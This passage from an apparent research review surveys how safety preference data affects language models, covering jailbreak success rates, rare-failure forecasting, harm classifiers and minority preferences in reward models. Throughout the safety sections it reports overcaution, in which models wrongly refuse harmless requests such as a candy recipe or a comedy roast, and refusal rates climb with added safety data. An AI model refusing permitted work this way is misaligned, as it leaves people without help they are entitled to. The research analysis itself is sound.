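It's unclear how far this result applies to preference pairs. Meta describes the experiment as varying the safety data in the RLHF stage, but says the training followed its recipe for supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers.

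The extra data also led to more wrongful refusals. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, they rose from one to eight, still only about 0.05%. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack" (a candy), the rate rose from 15% to 27%.

The safety score partly rewarded this caution. When a user asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the version with 10% of the safety data wrote some and got a safety score of 0.18, while the version with 50% refused and got 0.94. Some of the "worst" answers that disappeared may therefore have been harmless. Another error appeared only in the version with all the safety data. When asked to play someone with strong opinions about pizza and go out for a slice, it declined and recommended being respectful, though the first five versions had accepted. The helpfulness score on that prompt fell from 0.81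 to 0.04.

The experiment mainly shows that the model refused harmful requests more reliably but distinguished them less precisely from harmless ones. Meta didn't report the results by category at each step, so we can't tell whether the model also learned to recognize new kinds of harm.

### Refusals that spread to other dangers

Researchers can test whether a model needs examples of every danger by leaving whole categories out of training. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) did this with DPO in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They trained on pairs covering six topics, including cybercrime, violent crime and hate, and tested on three others: illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health. The test prompts were also jailbreaks, requests worded to get around a model's refusals, in styles absent from the training pairs.

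The jailbreaks' success rate fell by 10% to 30%, depending on the model. Three of the four models made most of their gains in the first 2,000 preference pairs. The fourth, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The number of pairs mattered more than the number of topics they covered.

Preference pairs about some dangers improved refusals about others, which seems to be a case of sharpening. All four models had already been through preference training by their makers, which probably covered weapons and drugs, and the team kept those topics out of only the last stage of training. The result shows that an existing refusal can become more reliable without new examples of the same danger, but not that a model can recognize a danger absent from all its training.

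Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, also found that DPO on one kind of harm, such as cybercrime, improved safety more generally. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, safety kept improving as the training set grew from 100 pairs. A further test suggests what the models had learned. The team took three models, with and without DPO on safety pairs, and trained them further on ordinary, harmless instructions. The averages were:

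| Model | Success rate of one jailbreak | Success rate of another | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.1% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Original, after harmless instructions | 73.5% | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| After DPO | 2.7% | 1.7% | 27.7% |
| After DPO, then harmless instructions | 43.6% | 14.9% | 17.5% |

DPO made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The later training reversed much of that increase for both, so a large part of DPO's effect seems to have been a general tendency to refuse. But the models with DPO still resisted both jailbreaks better than models trained on the harmless instructions without it, so some of the benefit survived.

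One explanation for the spread comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which reports that different types of harmful answer depend on a shared mechanism inside the model. *aiXamine* (2026) argues instead that safety depends on the category and generalizes poorly. It found an average gap of 16.8 points between a model's best and worst categories on ordinary safety tests, and a 47-point gap for jailbreaks. But uneven scores are compatible with transfer, because a category can lag behind the others even if training on them improved it.

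#### Thinly covered categories

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO to train three models whose built-in refusals had been removed, using roughly 11,000 safety pairs. After training, 29.7% of answers were harmful in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, compared with 16.5% in better-covered categories.

The team changed how training used the same pairs instead of adding data on the neglected categories. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard, according to how closely the model's own answer resembled the safe one. They then trained in three stages, gradually introducing harder pairs and updating the reference model after each of the first two stages. The harmful share fell to 7.5% in the thinly covered categories and 4.4% in the others, with almost no wrongful refusals on a standard test. A simpler version with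 a fixed reference model achieved about 70% of the overall gain.

Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the drop in percentage points was nearly twice as large in the thinly covered categories. But both rates fell by about three quarters in relative terms, which suggests a general improvement in refusing rather than separate learning about each category. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by only 1 to 3 points, so it barely reflected the change.

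The new procedure matched or beat ordinary DPO on the full dataset in both models tested when it used 75% of the pairs. With 50%, it did so in one model but did worse in the other.

The team also found that "chosen" and "rejected" often don't mean "safe" and "unsafe" in two popular datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Guan and colleagues used, a language model judged 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer of two answers. In part of HH-RLHF, it judged 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. A learning curve for "safety pairs" from either dataset therefore includes many pairs that don't contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one.

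### Dangers that depend on facts

The best evidence that later examples teach new distinctions comes from *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025), a study at Alibaba. Tan, Jiang and colleagues mixed growing amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples and scored two kinds of risk separately. In the first, the request conveys malicious intent, as with an insult or an attempt to manipulate. In the second, the danger depends on a fact, such as that acetomorphine is heroin while the similarly named acetaminophen is a common painkiller.

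The share of safe answers to malicious requests rose quickly and then leveled off, while the share for fact-based risks kept rising. The team then fixed the number of malicious-intent examples in the DPO data and raised the number of fact-based ones from zero to 100,000. Both scores improved at first, but later only the fact-based score did. Beyond about 3,000 malicious-intent examples, adding more made little difference.

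Malicious requests share signs that a model can learn from a few thousand examples, but learning the dangers of one drug doesn't teach it the dangers of another. The early gains are consistent with a model that refuses more reliably, and the late gains with one that learns about additional dangers a few at a time, as the long-tail theory predicts.

Preference pairs seem to be an inefficient way to teach these facts. When the team let a trained model look up information and check its own answer, its share of safe answers on fact-based risks rose from 72.9% to 90.1%. They made both changes together, so it's unclear how much the lookup contributed.

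More safety data also reduced general ability. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were:

| | Original model | DPO, 20,000 safety examples | DPO, 60,000 safety examples | Modified DPO, 14,000 selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, public test (BeaverTails) | 4.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Harmful answers, hard cases from Alibaba's search app | 46.2% | 29.1% | 22.4% | 9.8% |
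| Average score on general benchmarks | 67.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 67.9 |

Going from 20,000 examples to 60,000 raised the share of safe answers on the public test from 97.2% to 99.3%. That cut harmful answers to a quarter of their earlier rate, though on a chart the gain would look like a plateau. The model trained on the selected set did much better on the hard cases without a lower benchmark average. Because the last column combines a different mix of examples with a different training method, the table can't show how much of the improvement came from selection alone.

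### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Wrongful refusals can increase after harmful answers have leveled off. In experiments by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused few harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones until it had trained on about 2,000 preference pairs. At nearly 4,000, it refused more than 20%. The team then added data from other sources for two models. With 50,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused up to 35% of one set of harmless prompts and 70% of a harder set. The refusal rate of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model remained stable even at 100,000.

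The later pairs were still changing the Llama models when their safety scores had little room to improve. These pairs sharpened an existing tendency so much that the models applied it too broadly.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation by tracking how strongly an update on one prompt affects the answer to another. It finds that training a model to refuse toxic prompts strongly affects its answers to prompts that only seem toxic, as Im and Li's formula would predict. This also explains why refusals spread to dangers that weren't in the training data. A model that represents a harmless question much like a dangerous one will tend to refuse both, unless some training examples separate them.

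Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, compared training sets with and without such examples. They trained on example answers rather than preference pairs. Their own set, LIS, is half dangerous requests and half harmless look-alikes. The dangerous half covers as many safety-related features of a language model's activations as possible. For the other half, a language model rewrote harmless prompts until a safety classifier wrongly flagged them. The averages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were:

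| Training set | Examples | Harmful answers | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, dangerous requests only, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, both kinds of request, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, full | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| LIS, both kinds of request | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |

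Using eight times as many dangerous requests hardly changed either error. With WildJailbreak, which includes look-alikes, more data reduced both errors, so the model had learned a finer boundary. LIS did better than the full WildJailbreak set with less than 1% as many examples.

Li and colleagues rank the sets by a score that treats harmful answers and wrongful refusals as equally bad. A developer worried about rare but catastrophic harms might prefer the set in the second row to LIS for its 2.0% rate of harmful answers, despite all the refusals. The difference was larger on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave 9.7% harmful answers after LIS and 2.8% after the full TRIDENT-Edge set.

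Preference training can also refine the boundary between refusing and answering. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models to refuse dangerous requests in Hausa, first with example answers and then with DPO. The DPO stage reduced wrongful refusals to 11%, while the models still refused every harmful test prompt. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) paired prompts on the same topic, with one asking for a factual explanation of a political event or institution and the other asking the model to argue for a side. Training on these pairs sharply reduced wrongful refusals, and refusals stayed high for requests the developers wanted to block.

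The share of safety data matters as well as the amount. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 but left the amount of general data unchanged. General data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and wrongful refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of them. The model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis until it was trained with extra weight on examples of that kind. These versions were tested on only 34 harmless prompts, so the details may be noise, but the crisis refusals are a plausible case of a narrow error that needed its own examples.

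### What a clean test result allows

These harm rates are all high enough to measure with a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, but the harms that worry developers most may be much rarer.

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 1,000 test conversations sampled from real use. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations. In general, $n$ tests without a failure give an upper limit of about $3/n$, so it would take about 3 million such tests to rule out a rate above one in a million.

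Comparing two models takes even more tests. A developer would need about 16,000 tests of each model to have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 0.3% from one of 0.15%. If adding the second half of a safety dataset cut the failure rate in half, an experiment with 1,000 tests per model could easily miss the improvement. Splitting the tests by category makes the problem worse. With 20 categories of 50 prompts each, a category with no failures could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%.

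Developers can do better by testing only dangerous requests, as most of the studies above did. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, a 0.3% failure rate on those requests means 3 failures in a million conversations, not 3,000. This calculation works only if the test requests resemble those real users make and the developer knows how common dangerous requests are.

The judge's errors set another limit. Kumar and colleagues' language-model judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' judge agreed with people about 78% of the time, slightly more than their annotators agreed with one another. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, the measured harm rate will stay near 1% even when the true rate falls from 0.3% to 0.03%. People can recheck the flagged answers, but that won't uncover harmful answers the judge missed.

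### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A model that refuses a prompt once may give a harmful answer to it on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each test by estimating every prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Even when no failures are observed across a thousand prompts, these estimates can show how likely the riskiest prompts are to produce one.

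The method converts each probability $p$ into a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and looks at the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that these scores should rise along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The team fits that line and extends it:

$$\psi(n) = c + d\,\log n$$

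Here $\psi(n)$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and $c$ and $d$ are constants to fit.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend is a straight line in $\psi$, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then produce the harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the worst of the 1,000 tested prompts.

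To check the forecasts, the team generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured how likely Claude models were to reply with a particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. Some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of 10, and the average error was about a factor of 50.

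In a more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers and looked for key information in them. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so they don't account for new kinds of requests or attackers who adapt to the model. Each forecast also relies on only ten prompts, so it depends heavily on which ones are sampled. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar ideas to 7,725 queries, but these are paraphrases of just 309 originals, so unseen queries differ less from those already seen.

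Even so, the approach could help show what later examples teach. A developer could train one model on 10,000 pairs and another on 100,000, then compare how likely the riskiest prompts are to elicit harmful behavior from each. A fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would be clear evidence that the later pairs had helped, even if both models passed every ordinary test.

### Cheaper ways to teach rare cases

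If rare harms need their own examples, collecting additional general preference data is a slow way to get them. In the earlier example of three distinctions, 50 relevant pairs were as useful as 500,000 ordinary ones. Written rules, targeted examples or a separate classifier might work at far lower cost.

General preference data can make the problem worse. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained models with DPO on ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena, and their refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 9.1 percentage points on average and by 15.5 points on one test. This fits Movva and colleagues' finding that Arena voters dislike refusals.

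The strongest evidence is for targeted examples. Besides the results for LIS, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that 248 harmless examples, built from the same cues that set off refusals in the harmful data, limited wrongful refusals better than about 22,000 generic examples. While developing Llama 2, Meta had experts repeatedly attack the model and used the results for further training. Over several rounds, the number of successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter version. This rate measures how hard failures are to find, so it can keep improving after an ordinary test no longer reveals any. Other changes to the model between rounds may also have contributed to the drop.

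Written rules can produce training data for a danger before anyone has collected examples of it. *SHARD* (2026) generates guidelines for a harm category from its name alone, so adding a category requires no new labels. But a model trained on such data may still apply the rule badly. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), AI agents wrote training examples based on explicit policies. Adding DPO raised the share of safe answers on one test from 86% to 94%, but the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model answered fell from 92% to 81%. With a more standard way of selecting preference pairs, the model reached 100% on safety but answered only 52% of those harmless requests.

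What the examples teach the model to say also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. At every size, models that learned only the reasons for declining wrongly refused requests less often than models that also learned an explicit refusal. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained models to make the answer safe instead of deciding whether to refuse the request. This maintained or improved safety in all of the paper's four harm categories and made the answers more helpful. But the categories were broad, and one contained more than half the prompts, so the result is weak evidence about the rarest harms.

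A classifier can block harmful answers without changing the chatbot. Guan and colleagues tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety training. Their classifier used the model's internal activations to flag answers, and blocking those answers reduced successful jailbreaks from 50.0% to 4.2%, with few additional wrongful refusals.

Rare harms are difficult for classifiers too, because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones. In the same study, one of the best text classifiers caught 95.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.1% of safe ones. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million answers the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 21,000 harmless ones. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce false alarms but let more harmful answers through.

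The argument for targeted data is convincing for dangers that a developer can already name. But all three alternatives depend on someone having thought of the danger, or at least on the model or classifier generalizing to it. Ordinary conversations can contain cases that nobody thought to write a rule for, but a case that appears once in 100,000 preference pairs will hardly affect training by itself. Large collections of real conversations may be more useful for finding such cases, so developers can write fifty more examples of each.

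## Minority preferences

People with minority preferences can send the same common requests as everyone else but want different answers. Rare harms, by contrast, have few examples in preference data because few requests involve them, and a developer can fill that gap by adding examples. But when groups of annotators disagree, their examples contradict each other, and a model that doesn't know who is asking can't satisfy both groups.

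### More labels, same split

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer short answers to a certain kind of question and 20% prefer long ones. The measured share has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.4 points with 10,000. The extra 9,900 labels make the estimate more precise, but they don't help the model serve the other 20%, even though that group supplied about 2,000 of them.

The Bradley-Terry model turns this split into a reward gap of

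$$r(\text{short}) - r(\text{long}) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

RLHF and DPO both aim for a policy that multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. If the reference model writes short and long answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the tuned policy's odds are

$$\frac{\pi(\text{short})}{\pi(\text{long})} = e^{\ln 4/0.1} = 4^{10} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

When the preference data favors one response four to one, the optimal policy would produce it with odds of a million to one. Even a 60/40 split would give odds of 58 to 1. Training runs usually stop well short of this optimum, but more training on the same mixture moves the policy toward it.

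With $\beta = 1$, the policy would match the annotators and write long answers 20% of the time. But it would choose at random which users get them, so only 68% of users would get the length they prefer, compared with 80% if every answer were short. Ignoring the minority therefore gives a higher average score.

More labels would help if the prompts gave some clue about who was asking. For example, if people who like long answers also tend to write long questions, a model can learn the connection.

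### What a single score learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the annotator's identity. They prove what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns in this situation from unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from a fixed set $\mathcal{A}$ of responses. It ranks the responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

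$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b)$$

This is the average chance that response $a$ beats another response.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant reduces the benefit by 1 point for 80% of users and increases it by 10 points for the other 20%. The average benefit then rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But responses that mention the grant still lose 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them lower.

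If low-income students gained only 1 point, the average would be −0.6, and leaving the grant out would be better on average. The labels are the same in both cases because a comparison records which answer someone prefers, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always identify the response with the highest average benefit.

The Borda count also differs from a simple majority vote. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. But all annotators prefer B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C, so B has the higher Borda count. A reward model trained on all three pairings would score B above A, and one trained only on A against B would score A above B. Adding comparisons can therefore change which group's favorite answer scores highest, even if no annotator's preferences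 change.

The team tested a real case of hidden context with HH-RLHF, where an ordinary reward model gets no information about whether a label was for helpfulness or harmlessness. The test used pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
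| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, predicting a range of scores and using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and the range is wide where the labels conflict. More data wouldn't necessarily narrow the range, because it reflects disagreement rather than a shortage of examples. Ranking responses by the low end of the range avoids answers that do very badly on one criterion. The same rule could protect a minority from answers it strongly dislikes, but it wouldn't supply the answers the minority prefers.

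### Simulated majorities and minorities

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, an early attempt to measure the problem, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower limit on the distance between the reward function learned from everyone and the one that fits a particular group. The limit rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. It doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, so more data from the same mixture can't remove it.

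In a small experiment, 80% of the training pairs rewarded positive movie reviews and 20% rewarded short ones. The tuned model wrote positive reviews and ignored length. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different preferences, and the team varied the ratio between the groups. The first two accuracy columns below are the team's results for a single reward model on each group. The last column is the average of those two, weighted by each group's share of the training users to match a test set with the same mixture.

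| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The smaller group's accuracy fell by 28 points between the first row and the last, and most of that drop had already happened at a ratio of 2:1. A developer who looked only at the weighted average would see no difference between those two rows.

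Chakraborty and colleagues addressed this by training several reward models. Their algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains the models, and repeats. It then trains the policy to improve the result for whichever group is worst off. On three datasets, this policy won 56% to 60% of comparisons against the original model when judged by the second group's preferences. A policy trained with a single reward model on a 10:1 mixture won about 45%. Each result is noisy because there were only 50 test prompts, but the direction was the same on all three datasets.

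Always helping the worst-off group can give 2% of annotators as much influence as the other 98%. If those 2% are careless or malicious, everyone else gets worse answers.

#### Telling the model who is asking

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, looked for a method that helps the minority without hurting the majority. In one of their two tests, 500 simulated users each preferred one of five answer styles. Of these users, 60% preferred an academic style, 25% preferred a business style, and 5% preferred each of the other three. Every user supplied 20 preference pairs.

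| Reward model | Accuracy, three minority styles | Accuracy, two majority styles |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalized | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalized, then trained further on minority pairs only | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The personalized model receives information about the user along with the prompt and response. With this information, labels that had contradicted one another became consistent, and the model could learn that the better answer depends on the user. Learning this new distinction from the same preferences more than doubled accuracy for the minority but raised overall accuracy by only 5 points.

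PAFO starts from this personalized model and trains a specialist copy for each minority group. It then trains one final model to reproduce the matching specialist's score gap on each pair. The final model doesn't need group labels after training. Ordinary personalization accounts for 38 points of the 43-point gain over the single score that Zhao and colleagues emphasize.

In the other test, which had 100 simulated users, the minority was the 15 whose preferences the others shared least. PAFO ranked 75.0% of their pairs correctly. Giving minority pairs more weight achieved 73.3%, a difference of five pairs out of 300. Two other personalized methods did worse for the minority than the single score did (50.3% and 34.0%, against 56.7%), so giving a model information about users doesn't guarantee better results for the minority. Simulated users' preferences are fixed, which makes them easier to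 learn than real people's.

### The same preferences in another dialect

A group can get worse results even when it wants the same answers as everyone else. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They used rules to convert the prompts and responses in 1,843 RewardBench pairs into AAL, assuming that the better response in each pair would stay better.

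Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by an average of 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model scored a refusal above a response that gave a PIN when the prompt was in mainstream English, but it reversed that ranking when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also scored replies in mainstream English above the same replies in AAL, even when the prompt was in AAL. This result is harder to interpret because the converted text can sound unnatural, and the models may be penalizing that. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine models favored the AAL version, six favored the mainstream one, and two showed no significant preference. AAL speakers also may not want a chatbot to imitate them. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less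 trustworthy than a mainstream one.

The accuracy drop is a coverage problem, unlike the 80/20 split. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the data used to train these models, which plausibly explains part of the drop. Adding examples in AAL could help its speakers without taking anything away from other users, while adding examples in the current proportions would probably help much less.

### Keeping only what is distinctive

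If most of a minority's data repeats what everyone prefers, a developer might train on only the rest. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The data came from PRISM, in which people from many countries rate chatbots' answers.

An existing general reward model first scores both responses in each pair. The filter keeps the pair if

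$$p_{\text{general}}(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) < \tau$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the participant preferred. At $\tau = 0.5$, the filter keeps only the pairs that the general model ranks wrongly. Between a third and a half of the data remained, depending on the general model.

The share of the data left after filtering, a third to a half, is the general model's error rate. It includes errors of every kind, so it can't be read as the share that reflects national culture. The two general models ranked 41% and 37% of the test pairs wrongly. People with similar backgrounds also disagree often, as the researchers in OpenAI's summary study did. Running the same filter on American and British participants would have been a useful check, but the team excluded them as representing majority opinion. If a similar share of their pairs had remained, the filter would mostly be finding noise and ordinary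 mistakes.

One of the team's examples looks like an ordinary mistake by the general model. A Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese. The general model preferred a response that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the chatbot were the one asking. The participant preferred a response that answered the question, as most people anywhere would. The team says the filtered pairs shouldn't be taken to represent authentic cultural values.

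The filter can also discard group-specific content. The general model will rank some pairs correctly by luck even when they depend on a distinction it never learned, and the filter will drop those pairs. The filter also removes the evidence of what the group has in common with everyone else. The table shows how this affects accuracy for the smaller of the two general models, averaged over the seven countries. The last column is estimated from the other two columns.

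| Training on the country's data | All test pairs | Pairs the general model ranked wrongly | Pairs it ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| All pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | about 87% |
| Filtered pairs | 46.9% | 63.0% | about 35% |
| Filtered and weighted pairs | 62.7% | 40.6% | about 78% |
| The same, after tuning the settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | about 88% |

Training on the filtered pairs alone made the model worse than guessing. The simplest thing for a model to learn from such pairs, as from the forum votes that contradicted an existing reward model, is to reverse that reward model's choices. PAFO's minority specialist lost much of its accuracy on the majority's preferences in a similar way.

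To prevent this, the team gives less weight to pairs on which the general model strongly disagrees with the participant. If the general model gives the participant's choice a probability $p$ below one half, the weight is $p/(1-p)$, so a pair with $p = 0.2$ counts a quarter as much as usual. Tuning also raised $\tau$ to 0.7, which added pairs where the general model weakly agreed with the participant, and these count in full. The best version therefore learns mostly from pairs on which the general model has only a weak preference, and it gives the least weight to the participant's most distinctive choices.

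Selection helped somewhat. In a separate comparison, filtered pairs gave 63.7% accuracy, while random subsets of the same size and weighting gave 60.3%. But the tuned method beat plain training on all of a country's pairs by only 1.3 points, both overall and on the pairs the general model had ranked wrongly. The tuned method used less data but taught the model little more about what sets each country apart.

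The trade-off is larger with a stricter filter. At $\tau = 0.1$, only 11% of the pairs remained. Accuracy on the pairs that the general model had ranked wrongly rose to 54%, while overall accuracy fell to 46%.

Filtering didn't help the larger general model, which has 8 billion parameters. The best filtered version scored 61.8%, compared with 62.9% for training on all the country's pairs and 62.6% for no further training. Either the pairs contain little about each country that the model could learn, or there are too few of them. The samples are small. The team held out 15% of participants for testing, so a country with 30 participants would have four or five people in its test set.

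### Which disagreements a dataset can record

A model can't learn about a disagreement from a dataset whose design kept people from expressing it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most careful attempts to record differences between people. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which gives some idea of how strong a preference is. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

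Participants chose their own prompts, which shows what different people want to talk about but means that two people rarely judge the same responses. If Chileans and Canadians give different ratings, that may be because they asked about different things.

Kirk and colleagues also told the models to limit responses to 50 words, so that length wouldn't sway the ratings and participants wouldn't tire. As a result, nobody in PRISM could show a preference for long, detailed answers. The team could not have identified the 20% in the earlier example, however many conversations it collected.

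The choice of participants also limits PRISM. All of them spoke English, and the sample leans White, Western and educated. A Mexican participant represents Mexicans who do paid online tasks in English, a small share of the country's population.

#### Four answers with the same values

The responses may be too similar for people to disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, people chose among responses written to reflect different values. Some were more traditional or religious and others more secular, while some emphasized economic and physical security and others self-expression. Opinions varied widely within every country.

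The team then collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. In English, nearly all of them leaned toward secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of people's positions. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, so someone who wanted that kind of answer would usually have to choose among four they didn't want.

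Using more models or more randomness didn't solve this, but asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" worked. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-focused one rose from 30% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues then tried to teach models each set of values with four methods, including DPO. All four worked poorly with PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, and much better with the varied responses from a single model.

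So the models could already express these values, but the usual pairs gave people no chance to choose them. Asking for diverse values won't bring out every difference, though, and may do little for people who disagree about length or humor.

The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same responses for more than 2,500 of its prompts. If 20% of people hold some preference, a group of three annotators will include none of them 51% of the time. With ten annotators, the chance falls to 11%. The dataset also has many conversations from each annotator, so researchers can check whether a person's choices are consistent across prompts.

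### Personalized models

If a single score can't serve everyone, a chatbot could learn what each user prefers. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled preferences optimizes for an average user who may not exist. A beginner and an expert can reasonably want different explanations of the same thing, and a compromise may suit neither. Gârbacea also argues that personalization can help people with unusual preferences without making the chatbot worse for others. PAFO's results support this, but only for simulated users.

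Under the proposal, a chatbot would freely adapt its tone, length and level of detail, but would adapt on sensitive or value-laden topics only with safeguards. Factual accuracy and protections against harm would stay the same for everyone.

The small amount of data from each individual is less of a problem if people's preferences fall into a few common patterns. Suppose a model has learned from many people that 20% of users prefer long answers, and that users choose their preferred length 75% of the time. A new user picks the long answer in four comparisons out of five. Each long choice triples the odds that this person belongs to the 20%, and each short choice divides them by three. The odds go from 1:4 to 27:4, a probability of 87%. Five choices are enough because the model has already learned the common patterns from the large dataset. In PAFO's tests, too, the first example of a user's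 past choices improved accuracy much more than the second.

This shortcut doesn't work for a preference that hardly anyone else shares. It also doesn't help much when the preference matters only on rare prompts, because the user's ordinary choices may reveal nothing about it. In those cases the user would have to state the preference.

Privacy is a harder problem. Gârbacea acknowledges that a system can infer political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from preferences that seem harmless. The paper recommends collecting as little data as possible and letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned. For simple matters of style, it may be enough for a user to write "keep it brief" in the prompt, which requires no stored profile.

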